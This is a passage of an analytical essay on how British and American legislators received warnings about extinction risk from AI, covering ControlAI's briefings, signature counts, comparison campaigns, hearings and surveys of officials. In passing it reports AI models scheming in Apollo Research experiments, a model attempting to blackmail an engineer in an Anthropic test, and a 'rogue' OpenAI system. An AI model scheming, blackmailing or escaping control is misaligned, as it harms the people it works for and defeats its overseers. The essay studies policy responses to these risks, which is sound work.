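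This pattern suggests that legislators, like Soares's private admirers in Congress, worried about their own reputations at least as much as they doubted the speaker. If so, the staffers had noticed a real risk to reputation in repeating the warning publicly, and that risk fell as more people did so.

More generally, García Martínez advises asking how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and demanding much more evidence before changing a core message than before changing a detail. That rule worked well for ControlAI here, but a campaign that follows it will also be slow to notice when discouraging feedback is correct, and campaigns that failed this way seldom publish advice.

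### Inside a briefing

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two members of ControlAI's team usually attend. The adviser begins by explaining that in 2023 Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The adviser then hands over the list of signatories and introduces a few of them. The list includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the most eminent scientists in the field, and the executives Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians remark that even Bill Gates is on it.

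Some of them look surprised or uncomfortable. García Martínez admits to having felt the same way, then asks why these people are concerned. The adviser waits until then to explain the first steps of the argument for extinction risk, clearing up misconceptions along the way. A two-minute video from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, shows that some models have schemed in experiments.

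García Martínez also compares AI with other dangerous technologies, arguing that AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe, just as engineers have to show that a bridge can hold several times its expected load before the public may drive over it. García Martínez then presents polling and press cuttings as evidence that voters care. In a YouGov survey for ControlAI, 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before releasing them. Parliamentarians often ask to keep the cuttings.

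The specific request, to support the campaign's statement publicly, comes last.

Before the adviser explains anything, the legislator sees that people far better known than the adviser have endorsed the claim. So far the adviser has claimed only that these people signed, which the list proves. If the list makes the claim seem more likely, the adviser should lose less credibility by then arguing for it, as in the earlier worked example.

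ControlAI's results are therefore evidence about how legislators treat a warning with eminent backing, and much weaker evidence about how they would treat a stranger who simply announced that AI could kill everyone. This may not matter much in practice, since the list is public and any volunteer can print it. The headline of ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, also attributes the extinction warning to "top experts".

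Citing the signatories of the 2023 statement helps only as much as the listener trusts them. When parliamentarians suspect the executives who signed of hype, García Martínez points to the scientists who also signed, to Hinton's decision to leave Google so that he could speak out, and to employees who were prepared to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. The pitch would probably have worked much worse if executives had been the only signatories.

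The adviser's independence may have helped too. Several listeners, especially MPs and their staff, said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear from a group that dealt with the risks.

### What the signatories agreed to

The campaign statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by saying the UK can secure the benefits and reduce the risks if it keeps a promise to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

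Extinction appears only in the opening sentence, which reports what experts said in 2023. A legislator could accept that they said it and still think they were wrong. The signatories' own claim, that superintelligence would threaten security, is strong, but a legislator could agree with it while thinking of cyberattacks or a hostile state's weapons. The request is also fairly moderate. Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were asking the government to keep its promise, and opposition MPs who signed were pointing out that it hadn't.

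So signing the statement is a weaker claim than saying "I believe AI could cause human extinction". Supporters of the campaign sometimes blur the difference. lgonza and the co-author describe the statement as recognising AI extinction risk. Andrea stays closer to the text, describing a coalition of lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat.

The wording protects legislators just as the list of names protects the adviser. If a journalist asks a signatory whether they really think robots will kill everyone, they can answer that Nobel laureates are worried and the government made a promise. A statement that left out extinction would not have needed this protection. Yet few politicians would sign a statement that mentions extinction if they thought the idea was absurd or that its promoters might embarrass them. A signature is therefore fairly good evidence that the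 legislator found the team respectable, though it says little about what they think will happen to humanity.

Some parliamentarians have gone further in their own words. Lord Fairfax opened a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 by asking the government to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction". He feared there might be only about five years to do it (Hansard, 2026).

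### What the count leaves out

ControlAI never gave a comparable group of legislators a softer message, so the 48.5% signing rate doesn't show whether the extinction wording lost or gained signatures. If ControlAI had asked half the legislators it briefed to sign a statement about AI-assisted cyberattacks instead, with the same request for regulation, perhaps 70% of them would have signed, which would mean the extinction wording lowered the rate by about 20 percentage points. Or perhaps only 35% would have signed, because cyberattacks seem like somebody else's job.

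The count also includes only legislators who had agreed to a meeting. According to Andrea, ControlAI began with cold outreach to all British lawmakers. There are roughly 1,700 of them including the devolved legislatures, so the 125 signatories are about 7% of those the group set out to reach. Most of the others never refused anything, and García Martínez found that repeated polite reminders often got a reply from people who had just been busy. But some must have read the invitation and decided that the sender was a crank. The sign-up rate leaves them out, so it doesn't measure the credibility the group lost with them.

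The decisions to sign weren't independent either, because signatures attracted more signatures. A peer who joined in 2026 after three friends had signed may have been responding to the friends. The later signatures are therefore weaker evidence about the message than the first ten, which came when there was almost nobody to follow. García Martínez also credits part of the growth to developments outside Parliament, namely the visible pace of AI progress and the sexualised deepfakes that made AI harms a current political issue.

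The biggest omission is the half of briefed legislators who didn't sign. Nobody has published a study of what they thought. Some may have admired the team but had a rule against signing campaign statements, while others may have gone back to their offices and laughed. This matters because a message can win many supporters and still lower the speaker's average credibility. Imagine that the 48.5% who sign rate the speaker 6 out of 7, and the 51.5% who don't sign rate the speaker 3.5. The average is:

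0.485 × 6 + 0.515 × 3.5 ≈ 4.7

If everybody gave a milder talk a 5 for credibility but nobody signed, the extinction warning would lower credibility by about 0.3 points and still be much the better choice for a campaign that needs committed supporters. ControlAI could find out whether anything like this is happening by paying an independent pollster to survey the legislators it has briefed, including those who declined, without telling them who commissioned the survey.

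García Martínez had expected meetings with Conservative and Labour members to feel different, but found that party mattered less than other things, such as whether the legislator had a background in computer science, had worked on other problems that require countries to cooperate, or had a child in the technology industry. If audiences differ mostly in these ways, briefers who soften the message for one party are adjusting to the wrong thing. García Martínez also thinks that changing the message to suit a party loses trust, because listeners will notice the inconsistency.

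### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author tried to work out whether 125 signatories is a lot by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that its speed of recruitment was at or near the top of the group. Two of the eight didn't target parliamentarians: Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. For the rest, dividing the number of supporters by the length of the campaign gives these rates:

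| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Duration | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed the statement on AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
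| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against climate policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
| Results UK | Joined all-party groups | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 |

ControlAI's lead depends on counting parliamentarians who aren't MPs. Only about 46 of its signatories were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited MPs at about the same rate, with 192 in 5.5 years, and the People's Pledge recruited 87 in one year. Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, compared with ControlAI's three, though it also had some 75,000 grassroots supporters to put pressure on MPs. The length of ControlAI's campaign is also uncertain. The comparison counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would lower the rate from 94 signatories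 a year to about 75.

One figure seems to be wrong. lgonza and the co-author write that ControlAI had reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, and set this against the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. For 125 people to be 8.9% of the total, there would have to be about 1,400 parliamentarians. The Commons has 650 members and the Lords roughly 800, so this is close to the size of Westminster alone. The calculation apparently includes the 32 devolved signatories but leaves out the 279 seats in the legislatures where they sat. Counting everyone gives:

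125 / (650 + 800 + 279) ≈ 7.2%

In Westminster alone, the figure is 93 of 1,450, or about 6.4%. ControlAI therefore reached about the same share as the councillor campaign did in two months, though councillors are probably easier to recruit and their pledge came during a war that was constantly in the news.

lgonza and the co-author have ties to ControlAI, which matters because their post ends by recommending that donors fund it. They chose the comparison campaigns and judged how demanding and how novel each request was. They rated ControlAI's request as "high", the same as Zero Hour's, although Zero Hour asked legislators to back a particular bill, which seems to commit them to more than signing ControlAI's statement.

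Their argument about novelty is stronger. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency, and most of the public already wanted a referendum on Europe when the People's Pledge began. Before ControlAI's campaign, they could find only one sitting legislator worldwide, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. A campaign that started with so little support from legislators and kept pace with established causes can't have suffered a crippling loss of credibility. The comparison can't rule out a smaller loss, because the other campaigns differed from ControlAI's in almost every way, not just in wording.

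### Backbenchers and ministers

ControlAI's supporters, mostly peers and backbenchers (members who hold no government post), have raised the subject repeatedly. Three weeks after Lord Fairfax's debate, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened another on an international moratorium on superintelligence and began by thanking ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 29 January 2026). One speaker compared a moratorium with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and with the British committee that recommended limits on embryo research before scientists could reach them (Hansard). Lord Hunt's thanks are better evidence of credibility than a signature, because peers who thank a campaign group by name in the chamber stake some of their reputation on it.

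Ministers have been courteous but have promised nothing. On 26 January the government said that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week later Lord Leong told peers that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Hansard). Neither answer treated the question as ridiculous. In July a minister replied to a question about AI legislation by describing a bill to make regulation support growth (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

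Ministers hear far more from industry than from campaigners. lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside industry combined had 28. lgonza and the co-author point out that the comparison with ControlAI isn't like for like, because ControlAI was targeting backbenchers. But since ControlAI had only about one meeting with ministers, few of them can have turned it down because of how it came across in person.

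The campaign's first attempt at legislation was NC12, an amendment to a cyber security bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled the amendment in March 2026 with ControlAI's help, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it with him. It would have let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The text, published in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), doesn't mention extinction. It defines catastrophic risk as large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or "severe, large-scale harm to human life". It mentions superintelligence only as one of the possible causes of an emergency that ministers would have to report on every six months.

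ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel as saying that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. In the Commons on 16 June, the Labour MP Melanie Ward supported the amendment and warned that developers were "racing towards superintelligence", but her main arguments were threats to infrastructure and Parliament's slowness to regulate social media (Hansard). Legislators who had heard a warning about extinction were now making a case about national security. Some may have interpreted the warning as a concern they already had. Others may have still had extinction in mind but chosen arguments their colleagues would accept, much as cautious briefers do.

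MPs rejected all three amendments they voted on that day, and NC12 wasn't one of them, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They then passed the bill without a vote. In July Sobel said "over 125" parliamentarians backed ControlAI's statement, hardly more than in May.

The next attempt was much blunter. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Putting one's name to a bill written by a campaign group takes a good deal of trust in the group's competence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head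 of the civil service, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

This letter answers part of the objection that the original statement was too mild to mean much. It called for a ban instead of regulation and still attracted about three quarters as many names as the campaign had at Westminster in May, although the two lists may not overlap completely. But its signatories described a "national and international security threat", so the letter is better evidence that they wanted action on superintelligence than that they expected extinction.

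The government said it didn't support the bill. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November. Sobel introduced the bill under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law, and bills from individual members very rarely pass, mainly because they get little parliamentary time, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Ministers haven't settled on an alternative. Breese reported in October that the government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). In September, Parliament's human rights committee had asked for a comprehensive AI law to deal with threats to human rights (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026).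 If Britain passes an AI law, ControlAI's briefings will be only one of several possible reasons.

### Canada

ControlAI has tried the same approach in Canada with one staff member, who met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months, according to lgonza and the co-author. Canada's Parliament then held several hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which Andrea credits to ControlAI's work. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI (Andrea and a colleague), Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies.

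An invitation to testify is good evidence of credibility, because a committee embarrasses itself if it calls a witness who seems absurd. It also shows that the British results didn't depend entirely on British supporters vouching for the group to their colleagues. But several of the witnesses were prominent before ControlAI arrived, and committees sometimes invite people they disagree with.

Andrea doesn't give a Canadian sign-up rate, and neither do lgonza and the co-author. That rate would be especially useful because ControlAI's new campaign there is for a ban on superintelligence, whereas the British statement called only for regulation. If about half of the Canadian legislators ControlAI briefs support a ban, the mild wording of the British statement can't have been the main reason so many people signed it.

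## What officials say in public and in surveys

ControlAI publishes no American equivalent of its British list of supporters, but members of Congress have discussed AI in hearings, interviews and press releases since 2023. These statements help test one part of the cautious view, which is that politicians avoid or mock the subject of extinction. A member who raises extinction at a hearing presumably doesn't expect to look absurd. This is weaker evidence about how the same member would judge an unknown visitor who raised it, because an odd remark does less damage to a senator's credibility than to a volunteer's.

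### Fear and impatience in 2023

Several senators were openly worried about AI as early as 2023. At a September hearing on threats from AI, reported in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), the Republican Mitt Romney described himself as "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, and the Democrat Maggie Hassan said she too was focusing on the downsides. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told reporters in October that experts disagreed about catastrophe, but added, "When it's that severe, we can't take the risk."

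Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, said in September that he doubted people would end up "living in a Terminator nightmare", but that he was still concerned about "those existential things". He was more bothered that AI was already sorting job applications and choosing advertisements without most Americans realising it. He also expressed doubt about the people giving the warning, remarking that the technology industry doesn't often select for diversity.

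Valerie Foushee, a House Democrat, went further at an October hearing, calling existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction" that she didn't want to rank above bias, privacy or disinformation. Politico pointed out that Booker, Foushee and Vice President Kamala Harris, who made a similar criticism in Britain, are Black, unlike most of the lawmakers who sympathised with the warnings. Safiya Noble, who studies technology and race, found this unsurprising because Black communities bear most of the harm from existing AI. If she is right, the reaction depends on the audience, and more explanation of superintelligence won't remove it. A legislator whose constituents are dealing with biased software may understand the argument and still resent a visitor who talks only about the future.

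Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, made the most useful remark for judging credibility. In November, after the Future of Life Institute showed a film about AI causing a nuclear war, one of its staff urged him to restrict open-source models. He was noncommittal. Minutes later he told Politico that he wasn't sure AI posed such a threat, but he said of the people who talk about existential risk, "I believe that they believe what they're saying". He also thought their interests were too narrow, and wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

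The eighth of Senator Schumer's nine private forums on AI, held in the Senate on the morning of December 6, 2023, dealt with long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and said the aim wasn't to cause panic. He put AI that people might see as a "digital god" on the agenda and asked the guests to stop comparing AI with electricity or nuclear power. The first hour was for risks and the second for solutions.

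Guests at a Senate AI Insight Forum, including Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, disagreed about how serious the danger was, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar urged senators to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims", since people have had similar fears about many earlier technologies. Todd Young, a Republican who helped run the forums, wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring the levels of risk between doomsday and no doomsday.

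Schumer's group published its plan for AI legislation in May 2024. The plan and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk once, noting that some participants were "quite concerned" about severe harm and others were more optimistic, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. The senators treated the subject respectfully but left it almost entirely out of their proposals, much as Wasil's staffers had.

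### Lieu's milder tone and the lobbyists

By then many more people were lobbying Congress about AI. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 lobbyist hirings on AI issues in 2023, up 120% from 1,552 the year before. A person hired by two clients counts twice, and the total covers every AI issue, from copyright to defence contracts. According to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers relied on these lobbyists partly because think tanks, nonprofits and academics were struggling to keep up with the technology.

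Politico reported in the spring of 2024 that a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta was arguing that AI was more of a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would give China the lead. Politico said the campaign had already caused key lawmakers to tone down their worries, and its main example was Lieu. In 2023 he had said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems and had signed the public statement on extinction risk. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down. He told Politico, "Okay, maybe we should be scared," but said he would need to know what harm Congress was trying to stop before legislating.

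Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-chaired the task force with him, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He said his colleagues had become "much more realistic", accepting that AI could do serious damage but not that "an army of evil robots" would take over the world. He also called a licensing system for advanced AI "the wrong path".

Lobbying may have influenced both men, but Lieu's case is weaker evidence for this than it seems. He was already noncommittal in November 2023, the month before IBM and Meta launched their alliance to promote open-source AI. In June 2024 he told Roll Call that existential risk still worried him, and he was backing a rule to keep a human involved in any decision to launch nuclear weapons. He doubted that anyone had described the other dangers precisely enough to write a law against them. A Washington biosecurity researcher who disliked the extinction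 warnings had made a similar point to Politico, saying that "scary hyperbole" could impress a policymaker for two meetings, but the policymaker would forget about it if the visitor never proposed any action.

Lieu later had a more specific harm to legislate against. After OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure about its rogue system, he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would allow officials to intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend, according to a news report republished by Lieu's office. This definition covers far more than permanent loss of control, so someone could support the bill without believing that AI threatens extinction. Still, Lieu apparently believed that the danger might be real throughout 2023 to 2026, as he moved from alarm to caution to proposing a bill.

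### Two meetings that wandered onto extinction

In June 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with a film clip and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had broken free of human control. He said no country should release advanced AI "until we know it's safe", and announced a bill requiring artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, to follow human values and laws. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, members understood the situation to a degree that would have been "unthinkable just months ago".

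Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats" facing the United States and asked whether any country, including the US, could lose control of it. She attributed the first point to the written testimony of Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about an Anthropic test in which an AI model tried to blackmail an engineer. When Jack Clark, testifying for Anthropic, tried to reassure him by explaining the value of safety tests, Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better."

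Mowshowitz watched the whole hearing for *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025) and was less impressed. Most of the talk was about beating China, chip smuggling and market share. Tokuda asked two other questions before the one about superintelligence and left no time for an answer to it. Mowshowitz also complained that Clark repeatedly missed chances to tell members how serious the danger was. If he is right, the members were sometimes blunter than the expert testifying, as also happened at the dinner Soares described.

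A House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on AI and American power took a similar turn on April 16, 2026. Members raised the usual subjects, including pornographic deepfakes, energy use and government data. Then Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act before "the house is on fire".

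Crane asked his question sincerely, and the witness who disagreed answered him directly. In both meetings, members of each party raised the danger without seeming to expect ridicule. But these members chose to speak at meetings about AI. Many of the hundreds who stayed away may find the subject silly and have no reason to say so.

### September 2026 and the elections

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't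 control. That description links the warning to a complaint about billionaires that Sanders had made for decades, so less of the argument was new to his supporters.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion would cover AI that only equals people, so a legislator might oppose the bill as too broad without dismissing the risk of extinction.

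Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to Solender. Most were Democrats, but the Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Moran, who worked with Lieu on the kill switch, asked for prudence and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

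The following week Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate an AI-driven hack (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that he had chosen researchers instead of AI executives, and that senators wouldn't be performing for cameras. Tegmark came away believing that concern was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He has campaigned on the subject for years, so he naturally hopes this is true.

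Congressional leaders responded less eagerly. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House was due to meet for only four more days before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). A critic quoted by Common Dreams said that the Senate committee in charge of technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and that its top priority was a bill on college sports.

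That committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had dismissed the insiders' warnings as companies seeking protection from competitors, but he was also negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. LaCasse reports that, according to people familiar with the talks, Coxon's resignation had largely motivated them. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry police itself.

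Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. Before the election, House Democrats had begun preparing a select committee on AI with the power to issue subpoenas, according to LaCasse, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might still resist the idea. A select committee would give members a regular place to question witnesses about extinction, though they could just as easily spend the time on jobs and electricity bills. Any new law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The news site NOTUS reported in June that he had generally signalled opposition to strict AI regulation.

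### What the dismissals attack

Some officials still dismiss the warnings. They object to different things, and only objections to the speaker's competence or honesty are directly about credibility.

| Official | Date | Objection | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booker | September 2023 | Present harms are more immediate | Priority of the issue |
| Foushee | October 2023 | The risks come from science fiction | The claim and its priority |
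| Obernolte | April 2024 | Robots won't take over, and licensing is a mistake | The claim and the regulation |
| Lieu | Spring 2024 | Nobody has specified the harm to prevent | The regulation |
| Ashley Hinson | June 2025 | Anthropic's staff have ties to Biden and a large donor | The speaker |
| David Sacks | November 2025 | Donors are paying for propaganda | The speaker and funders |
| Cruz | September 2026 | Companies want rules that shut out rivals | The speaker's motives |
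| Unnamed House Democrat | September 2026 | Coxon is wrong, and extreme predictions discredit people | The claim and the speaker |

At the June 2025 hearing, Hinson, a Republican from Iowa, asked Clark how Anthropic managed possible conflicts of interest, since some of its staff had worked for the Biden administration or Open Philanthropy. Clark replied that the company's goal was to "win the race" and make reliable technology. Her question would have been relevant whatever he had said about extinction.

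Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, attacked what he called the "doomer industrial complex" and argued that Open Philanthropy's money had bought a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited as evidence a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show what the donations achieved. His argument also implies that the speakers were persuading people, which would be unlikely if everyone dismissed them as cranks.

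"Doomer" has since become a campaign label. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), by April 2026 political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were applying it to the whole AI safety community, which they accused of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would help Anthropic. Officials who accept this label might distrust a visitor from a safety group before the meeting begins. Talking about cyberattacks instead of existential risk would not help if they knew which group the visitor came from.

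The table includes only quotable remarks that journalists reported, so we can't tell from it how common each objection is. The objections from 2023 were mainly about priorities and evidence, while most of the later ones are about who is speaking and what they stand to gain, which suggests a change. The unnamed Democrat is the only one of the eight to say explicitly that an extreme prediction lowers their opinion of the person making it. If others feel the same, they have little reason to say so publicly, because it is easier to criticise companies and donors than a sincere visitor.

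### Forty members of Congress

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, CeSIA's head writes that 40 members of Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from "a handful" in early 2023, and that the number was doubling roughly every 5.5 months.

Those figures don't fit together. Early 2023 to mid-2026 is about 40 months. If a handful means five, then at the stated rate there should have been:

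5 × 2^(40/5.5) ≈ 770 members

Congress has 535 members. The count doubled three times in going from five to 40, so the average doubling time was about 13 months. If it had started at only two, the average would be about nine months. A doubling time of 5.5 months would be right if the count had still been near five in early 2025, so that figure may describe only recent growth. In a footnote, the post's author wishes the trend were as solid as one for AI capabilities.

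The post credits the count to an "AIPN tracker" but doesn't explain the tracker's method. AIPN appears to be the AI Policy Network, whose lobbying of Congress covers the dangers of uncontrolled superintelligence, according to congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. The group therefore has an interest in showing that concern is spreading. Its employee Beall also prompted Tokuda's remark about superintelligence, the kind of statement such a tracker would record.

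The count is a running total of current members who have "discussed" the subject, so it can fall only when members leave office. It might also include someone who mentioned loss of control to dismiss it. It leaves out people such as Romney, who spoke up early and then retired, which makes the starting number look smaller and the growth look faster.

In the post, CeSIA's head describes four levels, from knowing that serious people are worried (level 0) to being convinced (level 1), working on the problem (level 2) and championing it at some political cost (level 3). He places the 40's public discussions at level 0 or 1, so he doesn't treat them all as convinced, and he counts roughly three members at level 3: Sanders, the Republican Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a law that would make developers test advanced systems for loss of control and scheming. In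 May 2023, Blumenthal had suggested that a warning about humanity's continued existence might have been about jobs.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a second count that explains its method, found roughly 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously, about half as many as the first count. One AI model searched for every member's public statements on AI, and another scored them. The search found no substantial quotes for 151 members. The author spot-checked the results and found few invented quotations, but warns that the scores are noisy.

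The post lists 21 members: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Sanders, an independent. By its author's descriptions, seven worry mainly or only about losing an AI race to China, and six of those are Republicans. The other 14, nine Democrats, four Republicans and Sanders, have at least some concern about safety. So a third of the listed members who expect very powerful AI have heard, or settled on, the version of the danger that calls for developing AI faster. A commenter added that politicians can describe a risk well and still vote against every bill that addresses it.

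There is some evidence that members of Congress worry about how strong warnings make them look. In June 2026, NOTUS sorted 256 members by their general attitude to AI and classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical. When it emailed every member to check, Democratic offices sent anxious messages and called to say that "critical" was too simple, and NOTUS moved a dozen Democrats to "mixed".

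One of them was Dave Min, who had said at the April roundtable that without action "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". His new statement praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety and jobs. Only one Democrat objected to the label "positive", and one Republican office wrote that its boss was even more positive than the site had indicated. At the roundtable, Min had been talking about AI's effects on his constituents, not about extinction. But if Democrats don't want to appear critical of AI at all, some probably hesitate to repeat the much harsher warning of extinction, whatever they think of the person who gave it.

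### Surveys of local officials

Surveys can reach officials who never speak at hearings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. If both groups were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for this increase would be about 12 to 24 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

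Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. In 2022 officials were evenly divided on whether AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be good or bad, but by 2023 those expecting harm outnumbered those expecting benefits by 55% to 22%. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI's effects and differed more over policy. The same may be true in Congress, where party could predict how a member will vote on an AI bill better than it predicts whether they find warnings about existential risk believable.

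Only 30% of the local officials surveyed felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. This fits what García Martínez and Green-Lowe found in their meetings, and it comes from hundreds of officials who were not answering out of politeness to a visitor. But 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would make AI policy in the next few years, so many of them had little reason to learn about AI compared with a congressional staffer who handles technology.

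The effects in the survey's main results include surveillance, which 83% expected to increase, as well as misinformation, political polarisation, jobs, mental health and war between great powers, but not human extinction or loss of control. The results also don't cover what officials thought of people who warn about those risks. Someone who wants regulation because of surveillance may still find an extinction warning ridiculous.

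Local officials also differ from the people briefers usually meet, and the answers predate the large improvements in AI since 2023. A more useful survey would question congressional staff and British MPs, and measure the three outcomes separately. It could ask how likely they think extinction from AI is, whether they want a particular law, and how competent and honest they find someone who gives the warning. The answers would have to be confidential, because Min's office changed its tone as soon as a journalist proposed publishing a label.

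### Why officials talk differently now

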